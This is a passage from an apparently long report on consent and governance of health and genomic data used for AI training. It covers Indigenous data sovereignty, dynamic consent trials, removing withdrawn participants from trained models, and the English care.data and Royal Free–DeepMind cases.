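By then, First Nations in Canada had written down what they wanted instead of a ban. OCAP, which dates from 1998, stands for ownership, control, access and possession. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (2026) credits it to the First Nations Information Governance Centre. Ownership means that a community collectively owns information about itself, much as a person owns their personal information. Control covers every stage of research, from design to publication. Access is the community's right to see data about itself, no matter who holds it. Possession means physical custody of the data. It may be the most important of the four for AI, because anyone who holds a copy can train a model on it, regardless of what they have promised.

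The UN General Assembly adopted the non-binding Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples in 2007. It recognises a right to self-determination, and Article 31 includes "human and genetic resources" in the heritage that Indigenous peoples may control. In the United States, where tribes have their own governments, *Genetic research with Indigenous Peoples* reports that tribal nations have developed ways of governing genomic data, including research review.

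New Zealand's Māori data sovereignty network, Te Mana Raraunga, holds that Māori should govern data about Māori people, language and resources. One of its principles is *whakapapa*, or genealogy, which for a dataset means recording where the data came from, why they were collected and who was involved. A genome also records a person's ancestry, which gives the family and the tribe a reason to claim a say in its use. *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty* (2026) draws on work that extends Māori claims over data to algorithms.

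The San of southern Africa published their own code of research ethics in 2017. Seven years earlier, scientists had published the genomes of several San men who had agreed individually, and San leaders complained that nobody had approached the community's representatives. Its principles are respect, honesty, justice and fairness, care, and process. "Process" means that researchers take their proposal to the San Council and follow its procedure. The council can refuse to work with institutions that break the code, which is a much stronger sanction against an anthropologist who needs to come back than against a developer who already has the data.

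The CARE principles, which the Global Indigenous Data Alliance developed in 2019, combine many of these ideas. They call for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Their name is a response to FAIR, an older set of rules under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR covers technical matters, such as describing data so that machines can locate and combine them, and it allows restricted access, but it does not address who may set the restrictions or who gains from the reuse. For this reason, *Type-2 diabetes epigenetic biomarkers* presents CARE as a complement to FAIR.

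In practice, open data and Indigenous authority over data often conflict because research funders have favoured openness. *Cultural, ethical, legal, and social considerations in genomics research with Indigenous Peoples* reports that policy at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, leads researchers to seek broad consent even where communities would prefer specific consent. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a training corpus can be fully open and still violate a people's authority over it.

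The CARE principles are also easier to endorse than to practise. *Indigenous data governance approaches applied in research using routinely collected health data* found that 34 (40%) of the studies it reviewed described some form of data sovereignty, but only 15 described Indigenous peoples' sovereignty over their own data. In 18, state health services had to keep control of the data.

### How a tribal repository makes decisions

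The most detailed attempt to build these principles into a computer system is the Tribal Data Repository, which the Native BioData Consortium designed with several universities for health data from federally funded research. The consortium's *About Us* describes a non-profit research centre, founded in 2018 and led by Native scientists, on the Cheyenne River Sioux Reservation in South Dakota. This location puts its samples and servers under a tribal government's jurisdiction.

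Each tribe first decides whether to deposit any data. Hult reports in *South Dakota tribes seek restoration of federal support* that the team wrote 82 contract templates and related documents for tribes to use when researchers approach them. If a tribe agrees to deposit data, they are stored on servers in Eagle Butte and Wisconsin, which the team linked so that no data have to be kept in a commercial cloud. A tribe with its own repository can connect it to the network and keep control of it, according to ASU News' *Professor creates 'a safe harbor' for Indigenous data* (2025).

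A researcher who wants data finds the necessary contracts through an online interface and submits a request. Committees of tribal experts, including voting panels, review the request and can reject it. If they approve it, the researcher works on the data inside a virtual container and must follow the laws of each tribal nation concerned, the consortium's director, Joseph Yracheta, explained in an interview excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. A tribe that later changed its mind could close off the container, which would recall the records but not any findings or models that had already left it.

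Nobody has yet seen how well this works. NIH agreed to provide $9 million in December 2023, argued with the team over who would own the data, and cut the funding in March 2025 along with funding for other Covid-19 research. "We took the money and built the box," Yracheta told Hult, but the team never reached the stage of persuading tribes to contribute data. Five tribes asked their congressman to help restore the grant. A later NIH update for its tribal advisers lists the repository as terminated. In September 2025, Krystal Tsosie, the ASU geneticist who leads the project, was still describing plans to open the repository gradually.

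Simpler arrangements are also used to handle real requests. The Strong Heart Study, a long-running study of heart disease among American Indians, obtained written consent from each participant, and both tribal boards or councils and university boards approve its analyses. *Mid-life sleep is associated with cognitive performance later in life*, which used the study's data, describes the data as the intellectual property of the tribes, who must give permission before anyone shares it.

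In Bolivia, a researcher who wants individual records on the Tsimane must explain the intended use, the security measures, the possible benefits to the communities, and how the team will avoid stigmatising interpretations. The application needs approval from an ethics board at the researcher's institution, and then goes to a council of tribal leaders, community members, Bolivian scientists and the project's own leadership, according to *Increases in regional brain volume across two native South American male populations*. Another study, *Segmentation and morphometry of intracranial internal carotid artery calcification*, describes the Tsimane as the "primary gatekeepers" of ethical use. This slightly overstates their role, since they share the council with scientists, but a developer would still have to defend a proposed model to people it might describe.

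### What a community would need to approve

A tribal board can approve an ordinary study's research question and read the paper before publication. When the research produces a model, the board also has to consider what happens after training. *The world’s oldest living culture leads the way with interpretable generative AI* describes a health model whose developers try to address this. The model grew out of a maternity programme that Aboriginal women, Elders, midwives and researchers in Australia designed together, and it is meant to support conversations about mental health around the time of birth. The developers used de-identified data only from women who had consented to research. They want Aboriginal-led governance to cover the model's development, the interpretation of its results, access to the data and any later rollout.

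They also restrict what the model may do. It should not make automated decisions, determine who is eligible for care or trigger punitive action. These limits are unusually concrete, so a community can check whether they are being followed, which it cannot do with a promise of "responsible AI". But the model serves one purpose and one population and is not yet in general use, which makes it much easier to govern than a foundation model.

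Its developers add that synthetic data, artificial records that imitate real ones, should not be used to bypass consent or community control. The same reasoning applies to model weights, which are also derived from people's records. Weights are easy to copy, so a tribe that keeps its servers on the reservation but lets a developer leave with the weights protects only part of what it owns. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence in digital health for Indigenous populations* argues for collective authority over the data that AI systems generate as well as the data they use. To give a community that authority, a contract would have to specify where the weights are kept, who may copy or adapt them, whether anyone may sell access, and what the developer must do when permission ends.

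Local storage is easier to reconcile with training. Federated training keeps the records at each site and suits the consortium's network well, but the model's weights can still reveal information about the people in the data.

A community can use a licence to set conditions for later users of its data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that has trained speech-recognition models on recordings of Māori speakers, created a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, under which uses of the data should benefit Māori. But a licence binds only the people who accept it, and offers less protection against those who take the data without permission. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project in Canada found its material in AI repositories and demanded its deletion, according to *IKTRACE* (2026). These cases concern language, but the same problem would arise with a copied genome, and the consequences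 would be worse.

A developer may also break a community's rules without knowing they exist. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a technical standards body, addressed this with a recommended practice for recording the provenance of Indigenous peoples' data. IEEE (2025) published it on 14 November 2025, more than five years after authorising the work. The record discloses Indigenous peoples' links to a dataset and includes information they need to take part in decisions about its current and future use. Stephanie Russo Carroll, a specialist in Indigenous data sovereignty, led the process, according to the University of Arizona's *U of A expert leads process to codify the first global standard*. The Native Nations Institute's *The World’s First Indigenous Data Standard* lists AI and genomics among the fields the practice is meant for.

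Users of the Diversity Project's cell lines could have learned from a provenance record about the dispute, which many of them have never heard of, but they could still have used the lines because a recommended practice is voluntary. Honest developers can use a public label to find out whom to ask, but anyone else with the data can also see which community it came from, and some communities would rather stay unnamed. *Impact of social determinants of health on obesity*, a study of young American Indian and Alaska Native adults, does not name the tribal bodies that approved it because participating sites had asked for confidentiality.

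Tribes may also want AI models of their own. In *Avoiding the next digital divide*, Gray, Satterfield and colleagues (2026) argue that tribal nations are uniquely placed to shape and lead the use of AI in ways that strengthen their sovereignty. Collective rights would then include the right to train models as well as the right to refuse training.

### Who can speak for a people

Critics of group consent doubt that anyone can consent on behalf of a whole group. Where a people has its own government, the obvious reply is to ask that government. *A systematic review of responsible stewardship of research and health data* includes a Canadian study, based on interviews and focus groups with First Nations leaders, health workers and community members, which concluded that consent for genomics should respect First Nations governance. A recognised tribe's council can speak for it with the same authority,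 and the same defects, as other governments. Consent is harder to obtain from groups without official recognition and from the hundreds of populations that the Diversity Project's planners picked out with the help of a catalogue of languages, because a shared language does not give people a common government. If outsiders choose a representative for such a group, they may well choose someone who agrees with them. An advisory council like the Tsimane's is a reasonable substitute, but its legitimacy depends on who appoints it.

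Collective rights add to individual choice, so in principle a tribe's approval does not oblige members who disagree with their leaders to take part. The obesity study shows that practice can differ. It used records from the Indian Health Service, the federal agency that provides care to American Indians and Alaska Natives. Tribal boards, councils or other authorities approved the project in writing, but the agency waived the usual requirements for documented consent and for patients' authorisation. American law allows similar waivers for patients of any background, so this waiver does not necessarily mean that group authority replaced personal choice. These patients also had a tribal review that others do not get.

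The case is harder when a member wants to join a study that the tribe has refused. Tribal boards govern research on the reservation, but members can enrol elsewhere, and many live in cities. Forbidding them to volunteer would take away a freedom that everyone else has, but if they are allowed to, a few volunteers from a tribe as small as the Havasupai could put its genetic profile in a database it turned down.

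NIH's All of Us programme, which aims to collect health data and DNA from at least a million people in the United States, opened national enrolment in 2018. Native people in cities could sign up as individuals before the programme had formally consulted tribal governments. In 2019 it convened an advisory group on how to work with American Indian and Alaska Native communities, but *Health technology design considerations specific to Indigenous Data Sovereignty and implementation science* reports concerns that this was not sufficient consultation. All of Us also held formal consultations with tribes, and while these continued it held back the data of participants who identified as American Indian or Alaska Native. It agreed not to recruit on tribal land without the tribe's agreement, and to leave tribal affiliation out of the data that researchers see.

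The compromise respects individual volunteers and makes it harder to publish findings about a named tribe, but it gives tribes much less than OCAP would. Without a tribal label, nobody can identify which data came from a tribe, so the tribe cannot govern that data and developers cannot check whether a model works for its members. The DNA itself remains and may still suggest a person's ancestry.

Collective rights require AI developers to leave out the data of any tribe that refuses, but they don't require every tribe to agree, because each tribe's authority covers data about its own people. This matters for the objection developers are most likely to raise, which is scale. The United States has 574 federally recognised tribes. If each had an independent 99% chance of agreeing, the chance of unanimous approval would be 0.99 to the power of 574, or about 0.3%. A developer that left out only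 the tribes that refused could expect to keep the data of about 568. The model would learn less about a tribe that refused, and the tribe is entitled to decide whether to accept that.

Seeking 574 decisions is still slow, but a central archive can handle some of the administration. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Justice Department, has proposed one for tribal data from the studies it funds. The archive would hold the de-identified data as restricted, forward each request to the authority designated by the tribe, and give no access until that authority approved. Health archives could copy this, and tribes could publish standing conditions for common types of model, so that their boards would only have to examine unusual requests. General-purpose models would remain difficult, because no board could review every task that a model like Apollo might perform.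 A tribe would have to approve broad classes of use, which brings back the main weakness of broad consent, although a tribal board, unlike a single donor, can keep watching a project.

Reviewing requests also takes money and information that many tribes lack. *Tribes, long shut out from their own health data, fight for access*, in Kiowa County Press, describes how tribes have long struggled to obtain even their own members' health data. A board cannot judge a request well if it has never seen what the data contain. NIH still runs a programme to help tribes set up review boards. In the update that recorded the repository's end, NIH counted about 90 grants for American Indian and Alaska Native research that it had scheduled for termination or not renewed. It reported that it had since reinstated 64% of the terminated awards.

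## Dynamic consent and the problem of withdrawal, from 2008

A tribal board can keep overseeing a project after approving it, but someone who signed UK Biobank's consent form in 2006 can do little more than stay in or withdraw. Advocates of dynamic consent want to give individuals some of the same continuing control through a website or app.

Dynamic consent grew out of EnCoRe (Ensuring Consent and Revocation), a British research project that began in 2008. Its developers built a prototype that bound each person's choices to their data. They designed it for biobank donors, but *Patient Perspectives on Sharing Anonymized Personal Health Data Using a Digital System* suggests that the same principles could apply to NHS patient records.

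Jane Kaye, a legal scholar at Oxford, became the best-known advocate of the approach. In *Dynamic consent* (2014), Kaye, Whitley and colleagues objected that a paper form fixes consent at recruitment, although the research may continue for decades. With dynamic consent, participants could refuse one kind of study and stay in the biobank, give broad consent, or ask researchers to approach them about each project. They could also change their minds later.

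### From a tick box to a dataset

Australian Genomics, a national research network, built a dynamic consent platform called CTRL (pronounced "control"). Participants log in and answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" to separate questions about who may use their data and for what. For example, a woman can let universities study her genome but refuse access to companies. She can edit her answers later.

Software then has to compare her answers with a researcher's request, so both must use the same terms. CTRL's questions follow the Data Use Ontology, a list of terms from the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, which sets standards for sharing genomic data. The terms cover categories such as general research, biomedical research and ancestry research. Haas, Madelli and colleagues (2026) asked participants ten of these questions in *Individuals’ preferences for future biological sample and genomic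 data sharing*, the largest study to use them. One question was about companies, but none was about AI training.

FHIR, a standard format for exchanging electronic health records, can use a list of purposes that includes MLTRAINING, a code for requests to train a model. *Consent About AI*, a draft guide by Moehrke that has no official standing, shows how a patient could use a consent record to permit this purpose, refuse it, or permit it only for de-identified data. The patient could also permit or refuse a particular AI system, but Moehrke calls this approach fragile because each new model would need a new rule.

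The choice takes effect when staff assemble a dataset. In RUDY, a British study of rare diseases, participants can change the permissions attached to their data on their own page, and the team uses these permissions to determine what it may release when a researcher asks. Staff would include the woman's record in a file for a university but leave it out of one for a company. Afterwards the custodian can email everyone who asked to hear about each use.

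Her choice is harder to enforce after the data leaves. Kaye and colleagues proposed "sticky policies", machine-readable rules that travel with the data in an encrypted package, but these depend on the recipient's systems enforcing them. Purpose codes also depend on the requester's honesty. A developer could request records for clinical decision support, pass the filter, and then train a model on them. Moehrke accepts this as the same trust that much of healthcare data exchange already relies on. A secure data environment offers more protection, because the custodian can check what researchers run there.

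Most health systems cannot yet automate even the first steps. The Sequoia Project's *Moving Toward Computable Consent* (2025), a review by an American group that works on exchanging health records, found that the field lacks the tools and local policies to collect and share consent choices by computer. *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data* (2026), a review of the law and technology, reports that many systems in Europe still record consent in PDF forms or free text, which software cannot reliably turn into rules.

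### How many people changed their minds

The longest trial of dynamic consent is the Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study, in an Alpine district of northern Italy. It has used dynamic consent since 2011, partly because an Italian privacy code of 2003 required specific consent and fresh consent for new studies. Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues (2022) report in *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* that 13,393 adults had joined by 2018. Participants had to agree to biobanking and to research in several broad areas of health. They could then choose whether to share data with outside researchers, whether to hear about findings, and what should happen to their data if they died.

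About 99.7% of people agreed to share data with research partners, and 98.6% agreed to share it through research databases. Between 2011 and 2018, 22 people, about one in 600, changed a choice. The changes came a median of 18 days after consent, though one person waited more than five years. Most changes concerned findings or what to do after death, and only nine concerned data sharing.

Far more CHRIS participants stopped attending than changed their consent settings. Lundin, Melotti and colleagues (2025), in *Cohort Profile*, followed up 3,832 people who had joined the study by 2013. About 67% returned for another visit, while 21% refused or did not respond. Declining a visit does not withdraw the data a person has already given, so researchers can keep using the records of people who have lost interest in the study.

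People made less use of CTRL at first. Australian Genomics offered it as an extra to people in a study of inherited heart conditions, who had already consented in the usual way. *Evaluation of CTRL* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023) reports that 91 of the study's 600 participants registered. Of those whose visits the team could track, 78% logged in only once, and nobody came back to change a choice. Fifty participants later received an email they had requested, saying that researchers had obtained their data, but none of them logged in afterwards.

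Results were more varied in a much larger Australian study, Mackenzie's Mission, which offered couples a test for their chance of having a child with a severe genetic condition, using an adapted version of CTRL. Of 18,212 people, 4,288 (23.5%) answered the detailed questions about future research, and the others gave broad consent on a different page. Haas and colleagues counted 1,785 changes by 282 people. More than half were from "unsure" to "yes", and only 251 withdrew a permission. Most changes came within an hour of the person's first answer, so they look more like corrections than second thoughts.

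People who changed their choices later often did so after a specific event. Forty-two edited their choices in the week after they received their test results, and 43 did so after an email warned that the portal was about to close. One person made a change because of news of a data breach at a health insurer.

RUDY recruits people with rare diseases, who have unusually strong reasons to stay involved. Javaid, Forestier-Zhang and colleagues (2016) report in *The RUDY study platform* that by March 2016 the study had 380 participants, of whom one had withdrawn and two had changed their consent. The British study had 2,708 registrations by April 2020. Hamakawa, Kogetsu and colleagues (2021) report in *The practice of active patient involvement in rare disease research using ICT* that a Japanese version had received 58 applications by then, and 23 people had completed registration. Japanese participants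 had to sign a paper form by hand, which probably discouraged some people from registering.

One worry about dynamic consent was that people would use it to refuse research in large numbers, and these figures show that they did not. The figures do not show that participants were content, because someone may leave a setting alone either because it still suits them or because they have forgotten it exists. Mascalzoni and colleagues found that CHRIS participants valued being able to change their choices, even though hardly any did. People can reasonably want a right they seldom use, but providing it through dynamic consent is expensive if a phone call would work as well.

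Page design had a large effect on how many people made detailed choices. Users of the Mackenzie's Mission portal had to open an optional page from a dashboard, and about 23% made a selection. A group of 86 enrolled through a different system that asked the same questions during sign-up, and 87% of them made a selection. Haas and colleagues did not assign people to the systems at random, and most of the 86 had had technical problems with the portal. Even so, the gap is so wide that skipping the optional page, and so giving broad consent by default, is poor evidence that people prefer broad consent.

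This design could matter more than participants' views to a company that wanted to train a model. Only 33.7% of those who answered would let commercial organisations use their data, compared with 78.2% for universities. But if the broad consent also covers companies, a developer could use data from the 1,444 people who said yes and the 13,924 who skipped the questions, or 84% of the total. If everyone had answered in the same proportions, the developer could use data from about 6,100 people, or a third.

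Almost all of this evidence is observational. Haas and colleagues found no differences in trust, regret, satisfaction or knowledge between CTRL users and other patients in the heart study, but the sample was too small to settle the matter and patients had chosen whether to register. *Preparing patients for genomic testing in the era of precision oncology* (Hersch, Butow and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised pilot trial in Australia, which tested whether a dynamic consent platform was acceptable and feasible for people deciding about genomic tests for cancer. Such a pilot cannot settle whether people gain more control over the later use of their data. *A rapid review of the benefits and challenges of dynamic consent* (Lay, Gasparini and colleagues, 2025), which covers literature up to May 2023, describes the value of investing in such systems as "unclear".

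### Fatigue, cost and people without the internet

Critics expect repeated consent requests to tire people until they click without reading or drop out. Kaye and colleagues reply that this objection misunderstands the proposal, because a participant can give broad consent through the platform, turn off the updates and never return. In the heart study, more than 90% of registered users completed every step, and nobody asked for less contact. But 85% of the study's participants had never registered, and people who are tired of forms are probably over-represented among them.

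Surveys suggest that many people want to be asked for consent more often than they would respond. In *Public preferences towards data management and governance in Swiss biobanks*, a national survey, 39% of respondents wanted a biobank to ask them about each new project, 18% wanted it to ask once, and 29% said it would depend on the project. The bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm designed meta consent for people like these. Each person decides in advance how researchers should ask about different kinds of data and research. Someone might give broad consent for university studies of her hospital records, require a separate request before any company uses her genome, and refuse a third category.

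Meta consent reduces the number of requests, but people still have to learn a new set of options for each biobank or app. *The Social Contract for Health and Wellness Data Sharing* (2023) therefore proposes a standardised consent that is both broad and dynamic, particularly for data from wearable devices and health apps. A standard form would also help developers who combine data from many sources, since consent would mean the same thing in each.

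Neither proposal removes the need for a default. When RUDY adds a sub-study, it emails participants and sets the new option to "no" until they choose otherwise (Teare, Hogg and colleagues, 2017, *The RUDY study*). That is the most respectful default, but it would be a serious obstacle for a developer who needed new permission to train a model on an old cohort. If participants behaved like CTRL's users, who rarely logged in twice, almost all would stay at "no" without having considered the question. A default of "yes" would keep their data in the training set but would make the system opt-out for that purpose.

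Cost is harder to judge. Staff have to install the software, connect it to existing databases, write clear explanations and answer questions. In Japan, adapting RUDY took two years, and translating it was so laborious that the team built its own version. Kaye and colleagues expected savings on recruitment and renewed consent to offset such costs in the long run. There is some evidence for this from RUDY, which completed the new consent process in two weeks when it started to admit participants' relatives, against an estimated six months by post. CHRIS saved time with a film that cut the explanation staff gave each recruit from about 20 minutes to five, but a study with paper consent could show the same film.

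Digital exclusion was a concern in South Tyrol, where the oldest residents were the least familiar with computers and older CHRIS participants found the platform harder to use. The study gave them paper information, help at the centre and a telephone number for changing their choices. In the Australian heart study, age, education and gender made no significant difference to whether people registered when staff invited them at recruitment. Ethnicity might have made a difference, but the team lacked reliable records of it. Mackenzie's Mission provides little evidence about digital exclusion because its participants were mostly at ease with technology, and 40% of those who set preferences had a bachelor's degree as their highest qualification. A hospital's whole patient population would be a harder test of whether dynamic consent excludes people.

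### What European law leaves to individual choice

In theory, dynamic consent suits the GDPR very well. The regulation requires consent to be specific and as easy to withdraw as to give, and a consent platform can meet both requirements.

But large health databases often rely on legal grounds other than consent, and the custodian may then be following a participant's settings by choice rather than legal duty. Under the European Health Data Space, most projects will not need each patient's consent once the main rules on secondary use begin to apply in 2029. National access bodies will issue permits to researchers, who will work in secure environments. *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data* concludes that dynamic consent will work best where people supply or control the data themselves, as with health apps, patient-held records and schemes for donating data to research.

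Differences in national law complicate any shared consent platform. Finland permits broad secondary use by statute, while Germany is stricter and requires further ethical approval. The same choice by a patient could therefore have legal force in only one of the two countries. The GDPR also does not specify how a withdrawal should reach everyone who has received the data, so a research group in another country may keep using an old copy after the custodian has recorded the withdrawal.

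The review proposes a system in which a patient's digital identity confirms who is choosing, software checks the choice against each permit, and the secure environment enforces the result. A shared ledger would hold a cryptographic fingerprint of each consent as proof of what the patient agreed to. The health data would be stored elsewhere, because ledger entries are hard to delete and Europeans have a right to erasure.

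### Taking a person out of a trained model

Suppose the woman who refused companies access to her records had at first said yes, and a developer had already trained a model on them. Changing her answer would keep her records out of the next dataset but would not change the model's weights. Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, and the regulation does not specify how a custodian should treat withdrawn data in a trained model.

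Her rights also depend on whether the model still contains personal data. The GDPR covers data under a code name if someone could link it back to her, but not truly anonymous data. If the model has memorised some of its training records, the developer has a weaker case for arguing that its weights are anonymous because they are only numbers.

The 2026 review lists trained models among "irreversible data uses". This is too pessimistic when the developer still has the training data, because the developer can delete the records of a person who withdraws and retrain the model without them. Retraining is the cleanest remedy, since the new weights don't depend on that person's data. It is also cheap for a model as small as Delphi-2M. For a large foundation model, it may take weeks of expensive computing, so no developer would do it for each withdrawal. The developer could instead exclude everyone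 who has withdrawn from the next scheduled version. With a new version every six months, a person would wait three months on average. For the withdrawal to take effect, the developer would also have to take the old version out of service.

Retraining also requires someone to find her records. If the custodian has protected privacy by destroying the key that links names to codes, nobody can tell which rows to delete when she later withdraws.

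Sharded training reduces the computation needed for exact removal. The developer divides the people in the training set at random into equal groups, called shards, and trains a separate model on each. Predictions are made by averaging the models' answers or taking a vote. When a person leaves, the developer has to retrain only the model that used their data. With 20 shards, this takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. The developer can reduce it further by adding each shard's data in stages, keeping a copy of the weights after every stage, and restarting from the last copy made before the person's data went in.

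The saving shrinks quickly as people leave. With *S* shards, a single random withdrawal misses any given shard with probability 1 − 1/*S*. All of *k* withdrawals miss it with probability (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*, so the expected number of shards that need retraining is

*S*(1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*).

With 20 shards and ten withdrawals, each shard has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95^10) of losing at least one person's data, so the developer should expect to retrain about eight. With 500 withdrawals, which is one in a thousand people if the model was trained on half a million, the developer will almost certainly have to retrain all 20.

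Using more shards would reduce the amount of retraining but harm the model. With 1,000 shards, 500 withdrawals would affect about 394 of them, but each model would learn from only a thousandth of the data. Even 20 shards would be a problem for rare diseases. If a developer split Delphi-2M's roughly 400,000 people this way, each shard would hold about 20,000. A condition that affects one person in 10,000 would appear about 40 times in the full dataset but only about twice in each shard. Averaging 20 models trained on about two cases each is a poor substitute for training one model on all 40.

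A developer can sometimes plan for withdrawals that are not random. If a tribe might withdraw as a group, the developer could keep all its members' records in one shard and retrain only the model trained on that shard if permission ended. But the other 19 models would learn nothing from the tribe's data, and the developer would need to keep the tribal label that some communities want removed.

Approximate machine unlearning adjusts a trained model's weights to reduce one person's influence, without retraining the whole model. One common method reverses the usual training step, so that it lowers the probability the model gives to events in the woman's record instead of raising it. The developer also continues ordinary training on other people's records, to limit the damage to what else the model has learned.

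The target is a model that nobody could tell apart from one trained without her. Such a model may still predict parts of her record well. If she had pneumonia and then received antibiotics, it would predict the antibiotics because thousands of other patients received them. A developer who changes the weights too much makes the model unusually bad at predicting her record, which could itself reveal that she had been in the data. Anyone who kept the earlier version could also compare the two and look for what had changed.

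Checking whether unlearning has worked is also difficult, because the proper comparison is with a retrained model, and retraining is what the developer was trying to avoid. The developer can instead test whether an attacker could still detect the withdrawn participant's record, but a failed attack does not show that a better one would also fail. Researchers working on language models have recovered supposedly forgotten text by briefly training the model on related material, and even by storing its weights at lower precision, which showed that the unlearning methods had hidden the text without removing it. Mathematical guarantees of removal exist for simple statistical models, but they rest on assumptions that large neural networks do not meet.

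All these methods require control of the weights. A custodian that keeps the model in a secure data environment, as NHS England did with Foresight, can replace it with a retrained version, but nobody can do that for downloaded copies. Whether withdrawal is possible therefore depends more on whether the model is released than on which unlearning method is used.

### What programmes promise people who leave

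Existing promises about withdrawal, like UK Biobank's, mostly concern future use, and none of the terms described here commits anyone to retrain a model. When someone in RUDY withdraws a permission, the study keeps the affected data and samples but stops releasing them, and data it has already anonymised stays in use. CHRIS participants can withdraw completely by contacting the study centre, and may ask it to destroy their samples. In Mackenzie's Mission, participants' choices became final when the portal closed.

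A biobank recruiting today could explain withdrawal more exactly. It could tell volunteers that withdrawing will keep their data out of every later training run, how often developers must retrain, and whether anyone may release the model's weights. If the weights will be public, an honest consent form would add that nobody can reverse a person's contribution after release.

Delaying training would also help, and it needs no new technology. In Mackenzie's Mission, portal users made about 69% of their changes within a week of their first answers and 75% within a month. CHRIS participants who changed their choices did so after a median of 18 days. A custodian that held new participants' data back from training for a month or two could act on many early changes of mind before they required unlearning. The delay would not help someone who changes her mind ten years later, after a diagnosis or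 the sale of the company that holds the model.

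## Use without asking, with a right to object, from 2013

Everyone in the dynamic consent studies had agreed to take part, but most health records are about patients who have not agreed to join a study and may never hear of the projects that use their data. Governments and hospitals that want data on whole populations have mostly used these records without asking. Some let people object, as Iceland's parliament did in 1998, and others offer no choice.

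From 2001, English law let an advisory group acting for the health secretary approve studies that used identifiable patient records without consent. In 2006 the Academy of Medical Sciences, a body of senior researchers, complained that the group was too cautious and that NHS organisations usually insisted on either consent or anonymised data. The academy thought patients would accept more use of their records without consent. Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015), in *The social licence for research*, doubt that there were grounds for this confidence. Most evidence of public support came from people whom researchers had asked to join a particular study, and it may not apply to people whose records are used without asking them.

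### care.data

NHS England's care.data scheme, planned in 2013, depended on that support. The Health and Social Care Act 2012 had set up a national body, the Health and Social Care Information Centre, with power to obtain identifiable information from general practices. Every month it would collect details of most routine consultations, for purposes including research, planning and economic growth. Practices had to send the data unless a patient opted out.

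NHS England announced the scheme in a leaflet to 26.5 million households, according to *Liminality and the Limits of Law in Health Research Regulation*. The leaflet was not addressed to anyone by name, so it was easy to mistake for junk mail. Carter and colleagues point out that it explained the benefits of sharing information but not the risks, did not include an opt-out form, and did not make clear who would get the data. The Information Centre acknowledged a small risk that someone could identify patients with rare diseases, but the leaflet did not mention it. Within weeks, protests from patients and doctors led NHS England to suspend the scheme in February 2014.

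Patients could object in two ways. A type 1 opt-out stopped information leaving the GP practice for anything except the patient's own care. A type 2 opt-out stopped the Information Centre from passing on information that identified the patient. According to The Conversation's *Care.data has been scrapped, but your health data could still be shared*, the Information Centre disregarded type 2 objections until April 2016, although they should have taken effect immediately. NHS Digital's *Care Information Choices, May 2016* (2016) reported that 2.2% of patients had type 2 opt-outs. It also counted 1,461,877 type 1 codes in GP records, some of which were probably duplicates for patients registered at more than one practice.

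NHS England closed care.data on 6 July 2016, as Digital Health's *Care.data dumped after Caldicott review* (2016) reported. The programme had not collected any GP records by January 2015, according to NHS England's *Important information on data sharing opt out* (2015), and The Conversation confirms that the records were never uploaded.

Carter and colleagues argue that the scheme had legal authority but lacked a "social licence", the public acceptance that an activity needs beyond compliance with the law. Patients expect GPs to keep confidences, and the new duty to send records to a national body conflicted with that expectation. Patients also could not tell whether the scheme served the public or private companies. The leaflet alone therefore probably did not cause care.data to fail, and a better one might not have prevented the failure.

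### The Royal Free and DeepMind

While care.data was stalled, the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust sent identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to Google's AI subsidiary DeepMind without telling the patients. The trust had signed an agreement in September 2015 to share the data with DeepMind, which was building a phone app called Streams to alert clinicians to acute kidney injury. *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms* (Powles and Hodson, 2017) reports that the data included every admission, discharge and transfer over more than five years, along with blood test results and diagnoses unrelated to kidneys.

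The Royal Free trust justified the transfer to DeepMind as direct care. In English practice, a patient who accepts treatment implicitly agrees that the people treating them may see their records. Powles and Hodson reply that this justification cannot cover everyone in the dataset. The Royal Free itself says kidney injury affects more than one in six in-patients, so as many as five in six might have had no direct care relationship with DeepMind. They concede that the line is blurred, because the app also monitored patients who had not developed the condition. But some people in the dataset had never had the relevant blood test, and others had died.

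DeepMind said that Streams used a standard NHS formula and no AI, but the contract covered much more than the app. It let the company develop diagnosis and decision-support tools "across a range of diagnoses and organ systems" and did not rule out machine learning. The case shows how a trust could grant a company broad permission under a rule meant for a patient's own doctors, though it does not show that DeepMind trained a model on the records.

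The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken data protection law. The ICO's *Royal Free* (2017) quotes the commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, saying that patients "would not have reasonably expected" this use. According to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*, the ICO also found that the trust had not shown why it needed to supply 1.6 million records, and that patients had too little information to use their legal right to object. The ICO did not fine the trust, but asked it to sign an undertaking to correct the failings.

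A patient, Andrew Prismall, later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million people for misuse of private information. UK Human Rights Blog's *Misuse of private information* (2024) explains why the Court of Appeal rejected the claim in December 2024. In this kind of action, the representative can win only what every member of the group could win, so the judges considered the weakest possible claimant, someone with a single hospital visit for nothing sensitive, who was not upset by the transfer and might have posted about the visit on social media. Such a person had no realistic prospect of success, so the whole claim failed. The judges did not approve the transfer, and someone with a more sensitive record might do better suing alone, but few people would pay for a lawsuit over one record.

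### The National Data Opt-out and the 2021 GP data plan

The National Data Guardian, an official who advises the English health system on confidentiality, proposed a new opt-out in the *Review of Data Security, Consent and Opt-Outs* (2016), whose publication ended care.data. NHS Digital, formerly the Information Centre, introduced the National Data Opt-out in 2018 and converted existing type 2 objections into it.

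A person sets the opt-out online or in the NHS App, and NHS staff record it against the person's NHS number. It stays in force after death unless the person has changed it, according to NHS England's *National data opt-out*. Where the opt-out applies, an organisation must remove the person's whole record before releasing a dataset. The type 1 opt-out continued separately, through a form sent to the GP.

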